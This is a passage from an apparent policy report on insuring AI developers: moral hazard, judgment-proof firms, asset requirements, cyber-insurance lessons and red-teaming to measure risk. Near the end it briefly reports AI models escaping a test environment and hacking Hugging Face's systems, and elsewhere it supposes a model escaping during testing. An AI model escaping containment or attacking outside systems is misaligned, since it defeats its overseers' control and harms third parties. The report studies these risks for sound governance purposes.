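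The best form of partial cover depends on whether precautions reduce the chance of a loss or its size. According to Parra and Winter, if precautions affect only the chance of a loss, the policy should have a deductible and pay everything above it. If they affect only the size, the policy should pay small losses in full and large ones in part, so that the policyholder gains from keeping a loss small. A developer's insurer would therefore want a deductible to encourage testing before release, and would want the developer to bear a share of large losses to encourage a quick response to incidents. Staged release affects both the chance and the size of a loss, so it would call for a combination of the two.

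Economists disagree about whether competition leads insurers to strike this balance well. According to *The Welfare Economics of Moral Hazard* (Arnott and Stiglitz, 1990), Shavell and others argue that it does, because a competing insurer knows that generous cover makes its customers careless and weighs that against the protection they want. Arnott and Stiglitz call this argument "simply wrong", except in special cases such as a single kind of accident and a single insurer for each customer. In their example, generous hospital insurance makes drinking less costly, which leads to more car accidents. The hospital insurer ignores the cost of those accidents because motor insurers pay for them. An AI developer with separate policies for cyberattacks and liability could create the same problem, since weak security can lead to claims on both.

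Prevention by one firm may also protect others. A developer that stops thieves from copying its model protects everyone they might have attacked with it. Peter cites work by Hofmann and Rothschild in which competitive insurance markets always produce too much insurance and too little prevention when risks spill over in this way. In an earlier paper by Hofmann, a monopoly insurer can correct the problem by charging different customers different premiums. The monopolist benefits when one customer's prevention protects others because it insures them too. It does not benefit in this way if the people at risk from a stolen model are not its customers.

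When precaution is hidden, the effect of insurance is also harder to measure. In a model from *Supply, Demand and Selection in Insurance Markets* (2022), people who find care burdensome are the most eager to buy insurance. Insured firms could then have more accidents than uninsured ones even if insurance had changed nobody's behaviour. People may also misjudge what they will do once insured. In a laboratory experiment by Mouminoux, Plantier and Rullière (2024), some participants could pay to lower the chance of a loss after choosing their cover. These participants bought less insurance, apparently intending to rely on prevention, but those who had cut their cover did not then make more effort to prevent the loss.

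### How far the theory fits a large firm

A household is risk-averse because much of its wealth is tied up in one house. Shareholders can spread their money across many companies, so they have much less reason to want any one of them to avoid risk. This matters a great deal for the complement result, which relies on the difference between a cautious uninsured buyer and an insured one.

Suppose a developer worth $10 billion faces a 2 percent yearly chance of owing $9 billion in damages, and a safety measure would cut that chance to 1 percent. These figures match the earlier example, with each unit there equal to $100 million.

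- A single risk-averse owner with logarithmic utility and no insurance would pay up to about $207 million a year for the measure.
- A risk-neutral firm with no insurance would pay up to $90 million.
- Either would pay up to $90 million with full cover at a fair premium that tracks precaution.
- Neither would pay anything with full cover at a flat premium.

If the developer is risk-neutral and can pay for all the harm it is liable for, fairly priced insurance at best leaves its prevention unchanged, and reduces it if the premium does not fully reflect the developer's precautions. Insurance can still increase prevention at a firm that could not pay for all the harm, but through a different mechanism that depends on the firm's limited assets.

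As with loss reduction, the drop from $207 million to $90 million is harmful only if damages are less than the harm. If damages cover only half the harm, a measure costing $150 million would be worthwhile, because it would save an average of $180 million a year. The insured firm would not buy it, though the uninsured risk-averse owner would.

A loading raises the premium above the fair level, so a firm saves more when precaution lowers its premium. With a loading of 30 percent of the expected payout, the measure saves the insured developer $117 million a year. A risk-neutral firm would not choose to buy such insurance. If the law required it to, and the premium closely reflected the firm's precautions, the firm would spend more on prevention than it would uninsured. For the measure to be worth as much to the insured developer as to the uninsured risk-averse owner, the loading would have to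 reach about 130 percent.

Real companies probably fall between the two kinds of owner. Some AI developers' founders hold much of their wealth in the company, managers cannot spread their careers across many employers, and a large loss can force a firm to borrow on bad terms or drop profitable projects. A company therefore has reasons to act as though it disliked risk, though how strongly is unclear. Peter describes Schneider's attempt to model a risk-averse firm that chooses both how many workers to employ and how much to spend on preventing injuries. Even with many simplifying assumptions, the model yielded few definite predictions. In an extension by Di Mauro, uncertainty about wages and accident costs led the firm to employ fewer people and spend more on safety. Insurance that removed the uncertainty about accident costs might therefore raise the activity level and lower the care level.

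Field evidence could settle some of this, but Peter calls the lack of empirical work the biggest shortcoming of research on loss prevention. Peter also lists how much companies spend on loss prevention as an open question.

Parra and Winter offer a reason for companies to buy insurance even if they are not risk-averse. They suggest that companies often buy it for risk-management services as well as protection against losses. An insurer that has handled claims from 50 companies using AI agents may know which approval step would have prevented most of the agents' accidental deletions. A risk-neutral company would add that step if it cost less than the losses it prevented. A consultant could sell the same advice but, unlike the insurer, would not have to pay claims if the advice were wrong.

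## Liability insurance for developers that could not pay for the harm

An AI disaster could cause more harm than the responsible developer could pay for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how being judgment-proof (unable to pay in full for the harm one causes) changes an injurer's precautions and demand for insurance. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so the threat of a $100,000 judgment affects them no more than the threat of a $30,000 one.

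Suppose an injurer with assets y spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of causing harm h. Under strict liability, where the injurer owes damages however careful it was, the cost to society is x + p(x) × h. If y is less than h, the injurer's own expected cost is only x + p(x) × y, so it stops spending when

−p′(x) × y = 1.

At that point, one more dollar of care would still reduce expected harm by about h/y dollars. The injurer may also take up an activity that does more harm than good. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it could lose no more than its $100 million.

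### A worked example

Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets, and its model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm to outsiders. The developer is strictly liable for all of it. Better protection against theft of the model would cut that chance to 0.5 percent.

This precaution lowers the expected harm by 0.5 percent of $20 billion, so it is worth $100 million a year to society but only $25 million to the uninsured developer, which has $5 billion to lose. If the precaution costs $60 million, the developer should buy it but will not.

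The table gives the value of the precaution to the developer, in millions of dollars a year, for different amounts of fairly priced cover.

| Cover | Flat premium | Risk-based premium |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 |
| $2 billion | 25 | 35 |
| $10 billion | 25 | 75 |
| $15 billion | 25 | 100 |
| $18 billion | 10 | 100 |
| $20 billion (full cover) | 0 | 100 |

Thin cover has little effect, good or bad. With $2 billion of cover, the developer still loses all its assets in a disaster, so its own stake barely changes. A risk-based premium adds a saving of $10 million, or 0.5 percent of the cover.

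A policy protects the developer's own money only if it covers more than $15 billion. A $15 billion policy is the safest choice in the table, because it gives the full incentive if the insurer can see the precaution and preserves the developer's $25 million incentive if the insurer cannot. But in a smaller accident, such as one costing $3 billion, a policy that paid from the first dollar would spare the developer the whole cost. According to Trout, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil would prefer cover that starts only after the company has used up its own assets, which avoids this problem.

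The table leaves out one small effect. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that an injurer who pays a premium has less left to lose. The $2 billion policy costs $20 million a year, which reduces what the developer has at stake from $5 billion to $4.98 billion and makes the precaution worth $0.1 million less to it.

Insurance also affects whether the developer releases the model. Without the precaution, the expected harm is $200 million a year, but an uninsured developer counts only $50 million of that. If the model would earn $120 million a year after other costs, the developer would release it. Full cover would cost $200 million a year, so a developer that had to buy it would not release the model. Even a flat premium would prevent the release, provided the insurer judges the average risk correctly. Compulsory full cover could therefore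 make a developer less careful with the models it releases, but also stop it from releasing models that are not worth the risk.

Under a negligence rule, the developer owes damages only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts expected it to take this precaution, the uninsured developer would expect to pay $50 million a year in damages without the precaution and nothing with it. It would be willing to pay up to $50 million for the precaution, twice as much as under strict liability. But after taking it, the developer could ignore the remaining $100 million a year of expected harm when deciding whether to release the model.

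### Why these developers do not buy cover

At a fair price, full cover costs the developer $200 million a year but saves it only $50 million in expected losses. The other $150 million would pay for harm that the developer could not have paid for. Parra and Winter describe limited liability as an alternative to insurance, and in this case it costs the developer less.

Partial cover is no better value for the developer. A $2 billion policy costs $20 million a year, but the developer would still have nothing left after a disaster, and the victims would receive the whole benefit of the policy. A risk-neutral developer therefore buys no cover for harm greater than its assets.

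A risk-averse owner might buy cover, but only if it has enough assets. Shavell shows that when there is one possible loss and its chance is fixed, such an owner buys either full cover or none. Partial cover is useless unless it leaves the owner with something after the accident, and once it does, more cover is always worth its fair price. If utility is the square root of wealth, the owner in this example starts buying full cover at assets of about $10 billion, so the developer with $5 billion buys nothing. When insurers cannot see precautions, they offer only partial cover, which is worth less, so an owner needs more assets before it will buy any.

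Developers buy some liability insurance for other reasons. Trout notes that large corporate customers practically require them to carry general liability and cyber policies. These policies have limits far below the cost of a catastrophe.

A law could require developers to buy full cover. In the example, full cover would raise the precaution's value to the developer from $25 million to $100 million if the insurer could observe the precaution, but lower it to zero otherwise. Shavell describes a utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy. Once insured, the utility might cut back on safety inspections and staff training that do not affect its premium, even though it would have paid for them without insurance to protect its own $200 million.

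### When limited assets do not weaken care

Victims cannot collect money that a firm has already spent on precaution. T. Randolph Beard showed in 1990 that this effectively subsidizes precaution, since a firm that goes bankrupt would have lost the money anyway. The subsidy is tiny for rare disasters. In the worked example, it raises the most that the uninsured developer would spend on precaution from $25 million to about $25.1 million.

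When a disaster is likely, the subsidy can lead a firm to take too much care. Suppose a firm with $15 billion could cut the chance of $20 billion of harm from 50 to 40 percent. It would pay up to $2.5 billion for this precaution, which is worth only $2 billion to society. Trout adds that the subsidy applies to spending that lowers the chance of harm, but not to spending that limits its size.

Owners may also have more to lose than the firm's current assets, because bankruptcy can cost them all the firm's future profits. If the developer's owners would lose $10 billion of future profits as well as the $5 billion, the precaution is worth $75 million to them. Trout describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which the wish to avoid bankruptcy can even make a firm too careful, if liability is the main threat to it. If the main threat is ordinary business failure, the firm spends less on safety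 than its limited assets alone would predict, because safety spending makes that failure more likely. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in this second position, since falling behind competitors is a more immediate danger to them than a rare disaster.

### Requiring assets instead of insurance

A government could instead require every developer to own a minimum amount of assets. In Shavell's 2005 model, the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement if insurers can see how careful each policyholder is. If they cannot, either requirement may be better.

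Suppose that an activity has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 100, however careful people are. The expected harm is 10, so people who would gain 15 from the activity should take part and people who would gain only 5 should not. Requiring participants to have assets of 50 deters those who would gain 5, but it also excludes those who would gain 15 and own less than 50. Compulsory insurance for the full harm costs 10, which also deters those who would gain 5 but lets the others take part if they can afford the premium.

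Another of Shavell's examples favours the asset requirement. Half the people own 20 and half own 50, and care that costs 2.49 cuts the chance of harm from 15 to 10 percent. Requiring assets of 50 excludes the poorer half, who would take no care. The richer half take care because it saves them an expected 5 percent of 50, or 2.5. An insurance requirement strict enough to deter the poorer half would force the richer half to buy cover too. After paying the premium they would have less than 46.34 to lose, so care would save them less than 2.32 and they would stop taking it.

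These examples concern only the chance of harm. Citing a 2019 paper by Kim and Koh, Trout summarizes the research as showing that asset requirements may be better when injurers mainly control the chance of harm, and that compulsory insurance may be better when they mainly control its size. The claim about asset requirements fits Shavell's results only when insurers cannot observe how much care injurers take.

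The worked example suggests one reason why insurance might help more with reducing the size of a harm than its probability. Suppose an emergency team would halve the harm from $20 billion to $10 billion. Without insurance, the developer would go bankrupt either way. With $12 billion of cover, it would still go bankrupt after a $20 billion disaster but would survive a $10 billion one with its assets intact. The team is then worth almost $50 million a year to the developer, even if having it doesn't lower the premium. With $2 billion of cover the developer would go bankrupt with or without the team, and with full cover it would survive with or without it, so it has no reason to pay for the team at either level of cover. Moderate liability cover and loss reduction can therefore be complements for a developer with limited assets, although Ehrlich and Becker found insurance and loss reduction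 to be substitutes for someone who bears the whole loss.

Minimum asset requirements and compulsory insurance can both exclude firms that ought to operate. Shavell's earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude some owners who could easily afford the $100,000. Compulsory insurance is less of a barrier for companies than for individuals, because a company can borrow against its future profits to pay the premium.

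Evans and Gilpatric favour asset requirements for firms in financial difficulty. Trout objects that these requirements bring a firm closer to closing, because it must close if its assets fall below a minimum, so a higher minimum could make the difficulty worse.

### Which developers could not pay

Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout compares a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, with what each developer owned or could raise in 2025. The table updates this comparison for Anthropic and keeps Trout's 2025 figures in the other rows.

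| Developer | Finances | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars each | Yes |
| Anthropic | Revenue of about $81 billion a year in October 2026; planned share sale of $56 billion to $63 billion | Probably, if the sale succeeds |
| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion; estimated loss of $5 billion in 2024 | Only if investors provided the money |
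| xAI | Valued at $80 billion; owns or rents a very large computing centre | Possibly |
| Cohere, Mistral | Revenue of about $100 million and $30 million a year | No |

Anthropic's financial position has changed most clearly. Trout put its yearly revenue at about $2 billion and its value at about $60 billion. Trout counted it among the start-ups that $20 billion of damages could bankrupt, but considered it the most likely of them to raise the money. By the end of October 2026, its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

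Anthropic's ability to pay damages depends more on new capital than on revenue. The company told investors that it was profitable in the third quarter on an adjusted basis, according to Dina (2026), *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, but Deutscher (2026), *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, reports growing losses. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, Anthropic proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before costs, roughly three times the $20 billion liability.

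Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity, and EconoTimes reports that the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. If Anthropic failed, its suppliers could compete with victims for whatever was left. For example, if it had $50 billion left and owed $20 billion to victims and $80 billion to suppliers with equally strong claims, the victims would get only $10 billion.

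Trout considers xAI more likely than other start-ups to be able to pay for harm it causes, partly because Elon Musk, the world's richest person, backs it. But Musk could let xAI fail, because shareholders do not normally owe a company's debts.

Even the strongest company is judgment-proof if the disaster is large enough. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Suppose a developer with $60 billion could cause $200 billion of harm, and a precaution would again cut the yearly chance from 1 to 0.5 percent. The precaution is worth $1 billion a year to society but only $300 million to the uninsured developer. If the developer has $20 billion of cover, the precaution is worth about $400 million to it with a risk-based premium and still about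 $300 million with a flat one. Even the most cover that insurers would normally sell would pay for only a small part of a disaster that size.

### Other reasons for too little care

Trout concludes that limited assets are not the main reason to expect too little care from leading AI developers, a finding that contradicts Trout's earlier work. The argument rests on a framework in which a firm with sound incentives already takes the right amount of care. Insurance can therefore reduce harm only where something has distorted those incentives, and only if the insurer prevents more harm than its cover causes through moral hazard. Trout calls the resulting fall in harm a "net regulatory effect".

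In the worked example, the uninsured developer undervalues the precaution by $75 million a year. With a risk-based premium, full cover eliminates this gap, and $2 billion of cover reduces it by $10 million. Full cover at a flat premium widens the gap to $100 million.

Trout expects insurance to help most with rare, large accidents that hurt outsiders, such as a model escaping during testing and committing major cybercrimes. When customers are the victims, the developer has another reason to take care, because customers who know a product is unsafe will pay less for it. Shavell likewise finds that requirements to hold assets or insurance tend to be undesirable when a firm's customers are the only people at risk.

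Trout lists competition as the first distortion for AI. Competition encourages developers to make their models more reliable, because reliability wins customers. Work on rare catastrophes attracts few customers and takes money and time away from building better models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors extra safety testing could affect its competitive position.

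As further evidence, Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. The survey measures opinion, so it cannot show how far spending falls short of the right amount. Trout also concedes that fair premiums alone would not correct this distortion, since each developer would face the same trade-off as before. An insurer could help by setting minimum safety conditions for all the competitors it covered, so that meeting the conditions put none of them at a disadvantage.

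Safety research also helps firms that did not pay for it. If a developer spends $100 million on a method for detecting dangerous behaviour and four rivals copy it, the developer bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. An insurer that covered all five would gain from fewer claims at each, so it might fund the work. Trout expects such funding to favour methods that make existing products safer. An insurer would have little reason to fund an entirely new way of building AI that none of its policyholders used.

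Developers also share a reputation. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 damaged the whole American nuclear industry, and Trout argues that one AI disaster could do the same to AI developers. Because some of the damage would fall on its rivals, each developer has too little reason to prevent such a disaster. Even well-meaning developers could cause one by mistake. If ten developers each independently had a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one would release such a system. A mutual could let developers set standards for one another, though they would first have to agree on them.

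Expected government help can have the same effect as limited assets. If a developer that could pay $20 billion expected the government to cover $15 billion of that, the precaution in the worked example would again be worth only $25 million to the developer. Trout is somewhat cautious about this distortion. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, the companies relied on government emergency services but seem to have received little lasting financial help. A public backlash against AI would also make a bailout less likely.

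Finally, Trout argues that start-up founders tend to be optimistic and that the developer most willing to move fast may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Suppose the precaution in the worked example would halve the chance of disaster, and the founder believes that chance is 0.1 percent when it is really 1 percent. The founder would value the precaution at $2.5 million instead of $25 million. An insurer that knew the true risk could correct this through the premium. The developer would also pay the premium every year, which matters for managers who expect to leave before any disaster happens.

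Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from either. Trout replies that they have long experience with rare disasters and have learned to charge more when they are unsure. European rules, for example, require them to hold enough capital to survive all but about one year in 200. This evidence supports the claim that insurers will take rare AI disasters seriously, but does not show that they can estimate the chance of one. Trout argues for making insurance compulsory partly because overconfident founders are especially unlikely to buy it voluntarily.

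Trout does not estimate the size of any of these distortions, so the claim that they matter more than limited assets is a judgment. Trout supports it partly with a thought experiment, doubting that Musk or Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would act very differently if his company had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for a major accident. If that is right, a premium discount of $100 million a year would probably not change their behaviour much either. To change it, an insurer would have to refuse cover to developers that did not take specific precautions, which it can do only if it can check whether they have taken them.

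## What insurers must observe, and the record of cyber insurance

Insurers can act only on the information they have, and some of their tools for reducing losses require far more of it than others. *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, describes these tools and argues that insurers can regulate safety well. The Cato Institute published a condensed version.

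### The insurer's tools

A deductible requires the least information, because the insurer needs to know only that a covered loss happened and how large it was. Even that can be hard to establish for AI. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that when an attacker uses an AI tool to write malicious software, the victim and the insurer may never learn that AI played a part. Nobody then makes a claim against the developer, so the developer pays no deductible. The policyholder must also still exist to pay the deductible when the claim arrives. Trout gives the example of asbestos exposures in the 1950s and 1960s, which led to lawsuits decades later.

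To set a risk-based premium, an insurer must know which precautions the policyholder takes and how much each one lowers the expected loss. Ben-Shahar and Logue write that insurers find this out through detailed application forms, site surveys, penalties for false answers, and data that they pool through industry bureaus. The insurer only has to set a discount for each precaution, because policyholders will then take the precautions that cost them less than the discount. Ben-Shahar and Logue add that although a policyholder knows which precautions it has taken, the insurer often knows better how well they work.

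Insurers can also base a premium on the policyholder's past losses, which is called experience rating. This method requires no information about precautions, but it works only if losses are frequent. A developer whose model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one. If a precaution halved the yearly risk, the chance of ten years without a disaster would be about 95 percent. An insurer can therefore learn almost nothing from a clean record about whether the developer took the precaution.

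An insurer that cannot work out the right discount for a precaution can still make it a condition of cover. The insurer must be confident that the precaution is worthwhile for nearly all its customers, and able to confirm that each customer has it and keeps it running. Trout suggests requiring protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. The insurer would not need to know whether the protection stops half of these attacks or nine-tenths. However, a condition gives customers no reason to do more than it requires.

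Inspection can supply the facts that premiums and conditions depend on. Pollution insurers send engineers to look at landfills, and nuclear insurers inspect power plants. The inspector needs access, expertise, and some assurance that the site will be much the same next month. The inspection also has to be worth its cost. Trout puts the typical price of a cyber policy at 0.05 to 0.5 percent of its limit, so a policy with a $10 million limit brings in at most $50,000 a year, which would cover little of a thorough technical audit. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. According to research Trout cites, insurers can themselves be liable when they take on serious safety work for a policyholder, which may discourage them from doing it.

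An insurer can postpone most of its checking until after a loss if it reserves the right to refuse payment. Ben-Shahar and Logue explain that it can trust the answers on application forms at first, then closely examine only the forms of policyholders who claim. If ten of its 1,000 policyholders claim in a year, it investigates those ten, and the fear of losing cover gives the other 990 a reason to answer honestly. The insurer needs reliable evidence of what the policyholder was doing before the loss, such as unaltered logs.

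When a liability insurer refuses to pay a claim, the loss can fall on the victims rather than the developer. This happens when the harm exceeds the developer's assets and cover combined, because the developer then loses everything whether or not the insurer pays.

For safety research, an insurer needs to know what caused losses at many firms, in enough detail to tell which measures would have prevented them. If real losses are too few, it can simulate them. American home insurers, for example, fund a facility that tests building methods against artificial hurricanes. Researchers disagree about whether insurers want risks to fall. In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat argue that each insurer gains in the short term when its customers become safer, but that insurers as a group need risk to continue. Trout replies that compulsory cover would ease this conflict, because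 even very safe customers would have to buy a policy.

### Can insurers regulate well?

Ben-Shahar and Logue think insurers sometimes regulate better than governments do. An insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, but a government agency does not bear its mistakes in the same way. Liability insurers also turn the law's vague requirement of reasonable care into specific instructions, and their premiums work like a tax on expected harm.

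Ben-Shahar and Logue expect liability insurers to do this much better than first-party insurers. A health insurer rarely knows which products its customers use, but a manufacturer's liability insurer asks how the company designs, makes and inspects each product, and how many it sells. Some of their best evidence is direct evidence that experience rating in workers' compensation, the American system of insurance for injuries at work, has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms.

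In 2022 two other legal scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, argued that such claims go too far. They think most of what insurers do about safety only repairs part of the damage from moral hazard. According to Trout, they also argue that a deductible is not really a tool, because it simply leaves part of the loss uninsured. Trout answers that even a small deductible can change behaviour more than its size suggests.

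Abraham and Schwarcz argue that an insured firm should be compared with a firm that has no insurance. In the earlier example, better protection against theft of a model was worth $25 million a year to an uninsured developer and nothing to one with full cover at a flat premium. A $15 million discount for the protection would greatly reduce moral hazard, but the insured developer would still be less willing to pay for the protection than if it were uninsured. It would be more willing only if the discount exceeded $25 million.

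The two sides partly agree. Ben-Shahar and Logue do not claim that insurers always regulate well, and Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurers specialising in one industry can reduce losses. Much of their disagreement is about how often an insurer can see enough to reward the right precautions. Ben-Shahar and Logue's examples are mostly of visible and fairly common losses, such as injured workers and damaged houses. Cyber insurance is a harder test of whether insurers can do this, and a closer parallel to AI, because the risk changes quickly and victims often prefer to hide their losses.

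### The hopes for cyber insurance

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to report breaches of personal data. Lawsuits followed, and insurers developed policies to pay for them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, describe a meeting that the Department of Homeland Security held in October 2012 on how to expand this market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from their claims data which security measures worked, and charge lower premiums to policyholders who used them. Insurers could also revise their policies every year, while a regulation might take many years to pass. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to make computer systems more secure. They expect the same of insurance for AI.

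Trout (2026) replied in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have begun to solve these problems and that even imperfect pricing can do some good.

#### Missing data

Companies did not have to report most incidents other than breaches of personal data, and many did not disclose them, to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Insurers therefore knew little about how often other attacks happened or what they cost. Their own claims files were also incomplete, partly because the lawyers they supplied sometimes kept investigators' findings off the record. When insurers did have good data, attackers could change their methods and make the data obsolete.

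Trout accepts that information was a problem and says that disclosure laws have helped. Two industry groups have also started to pool data on losses. This progress has been slow, given that cyber insurance dates from the late 1990s. Congress passed a broader reporting law in 2022, but its requirements had not taken effect by late 2025. Schwarcz and Wolff think that such reporting could have started 20 years earlier if regulators had not left it to the private sector.

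#### Questionnaires and scanning

Insurers have mostly judged a company's security by sending it a long questionnaire. A company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. It can also say that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), forgetting that some old accounts lack it. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many insurers keep using questionnaires because more thorough checks would annoy customers, who could go to a competitor.

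Trout replies that insurers now scan policyholders' systems continuously for weaknesses and work with large cloud companies that already hold much of the information insurers need. Frequent checks matter because attackers now exploit newly disclosed software flaws too quickly for an annual questionnaire to keep up. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from an American policy institute, cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use by attackers fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026.

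Scanning is an improvement, but an outside scan can find a server that is missing an update more easily than it can find an employee who approves every request without reading it. CSIS is also less impressed than Trout by insurers' progress, concluding that insurers never acquired the means to observe their customers' security from the inside and so "priced risk without disciplining it".

#### Uncertain safeguards

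Many insurers require encryption, firewalls and multi-factor authentication, but Schwarcz and Wolff find that insurers often lack good evidence about which measures work best. An insurer may not even know which measures a customer had in place when an incident occurred.

Trout points out that insurers have nevertheless agreed on some requirements, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which is software that watches individual computers for signs of attack. This is good evidence that insurers can raise minimum standards even when they cannot price each customer's risk. It is weaker evidence that they can discover what works, since security specialists recommended multi-factor authentication long before insurers required it.

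#### Ransomware and loss ratios

In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced an unexpected surge in claims for ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff take this as a sign of how poorly insurers understood the risk. Insurers may even have increased the risk, and CSIS notes the argument that they helped finance the criminals by routinely reimbursing ransoms.

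Trout attributes the excess losses largely to the pandemic, when companies moved staff to remote work faster than they could secure it. This may explain much of the surge, but it cannot explain the part that came in 2019, before the pandemic. Premiums and losses later returned to roughly their earlier levels.

Trout's broader evidence is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Insurers typically aim for 40 to 60 percent. A ratio above 90 percent suggests that they charged too little or had unusually high claims, and one below 40 percent suggests that they charged too much. In 2017 the WannaCry attack cost insurers about $60 million and NotPetya about $3 billion, yet the American industry's cyber loss ratio was only 32.4 percent. Among the insurers that wrote the largest and most complex policies, only about 5 percent had ratios above 100 percent between 2015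 and 2017. Even those insurers rarely went above 130 percent, and they usually recovered within a year or two.

These figures show that cyber insurance has been profitable, but not that its prices were accurate. By Trout's own standard, 32.4 percent suggests that insurers overcharged. Trout also acknowledges that they protected their profits by excluding or limiting cover for catastrophes. Insurers have also not yet faced a worst-case event. The cyber insurer Coalition estimated in 2023 that a 1-in-250-year event would cause $30 billion in insured American losses, ten times what NotPetya cost insurers.

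### Is a good average price enough?

Most insurers set cyber premiums by revenue and industry because they could not easily tell careful companies from careless ones. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that this may keep insurers solvent, but a company that improves its security gets no discount. Trout concedes that healthy loss ratios are weak evidence that each policyholder pays the right price.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies of equal size. The 50 careful companies have expected claims of $1 million a year each, and the 50 careless ones $3 million. The insurer charges every company $4 million a year, so its expected loss ratio is 50 percent, which is its target.

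Being careful costs a company $500,000 a year. A company that stops saves that amount and adds $2 million to the insurer's expected claims. Because the insurer spreads the increase over 100 companies, the company's own premium rises by only $40,000. If all the careful companies stop for the same reason, total expected claims rise from $200 million to $300 million and the insurer raises everyone's premium to $6 million. Its loss ratio is still 50 percent, so the ratio can stay stable while care falls sharply.

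Trout replies that premiums based on size still discourage companies from doing too much of a dangerous activity. Suppose each company is considering a new AI service, with expected harm of $1 million a year if the company is careful and $3 million if it is careless. The insurer cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, so it charges each the average, $2 million, with no loading. The table shows each company's decision and whether it is the right one for society.

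| Yearly earnings before insurance | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| $0.8 million | Does not launch (right) | Does not launch (right) |
| $1.5 million | Does not launch (wrong) | Does not launch (right) |
| $2.5 million | Launches (right) | Launches (wrong) |
| $3.5 million | Launches (right) | Launches (right) |

An uninsured company with no assets to lose would launch in all eight cases and be wrong in four of them. The crude premium would prevent three of those mistakes and cause one new one. This example supports Trout's argument, which matters for AI if competition pushes developers to release products too quickly and too widely.

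To discourage dangerous activity, a premium must be based on a measure that rises with the danger. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CSIS, OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards to test how well they could hack. Such a test earns no revenue, so a premium based on revenue would not discourage it. The insurer would have to base the premium on the tests and would depend on the developer to report them.

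Size-based premiums can restrain a developer's activity while conditions of cover set a minimum level of care, but neither gives the developer a reason to exceed that minimum. To create that incentive, the insurer would have to measure how safe each developer's systems are.

### Measuring the risk of an AI system

Insurers know little about how their customers use AI. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market. According to CSIS, most answers rested on opinion because insurers collected little data on AI use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that nearly half of surveyed Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five surveyed businesses reported mature governance of AI agents. The questions differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. The paper appears to be a report that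 CSIS attributes to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, which has an interest in showing that other insurers are unprepared.

Some AI risks should be fairly easy to measure. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to cope with self-driving vehicle crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to produce good data. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, sells a policy that pays if an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Both the customer and the insurer can check the accuracy, but the policy covers only a narrow kind of failure.

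#### Red-teaming

Trout argues that the lack of past losses matters less for AI than it did for nuclear power, because insurers can generate data themselves. They can attack a live AI system to see how it fails (red-teaming), whereas nobody can cheaply stress-test a nuclear plant.

The number of tests needed depends on how rare the failure is. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, an insurer can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. An agent with that failure rate that performs a million tasks a year could still fail nearly 1,000 times. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million attempts, an insurer would need about three million tests without a failure. The tests must also resemble real use, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

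Red-teaming shows how often a system fails but not what a failure costs. Trout notes that insurers already know the cost of some consequences, such as intellectual property lawsuits. But the losses that CSIS lists range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

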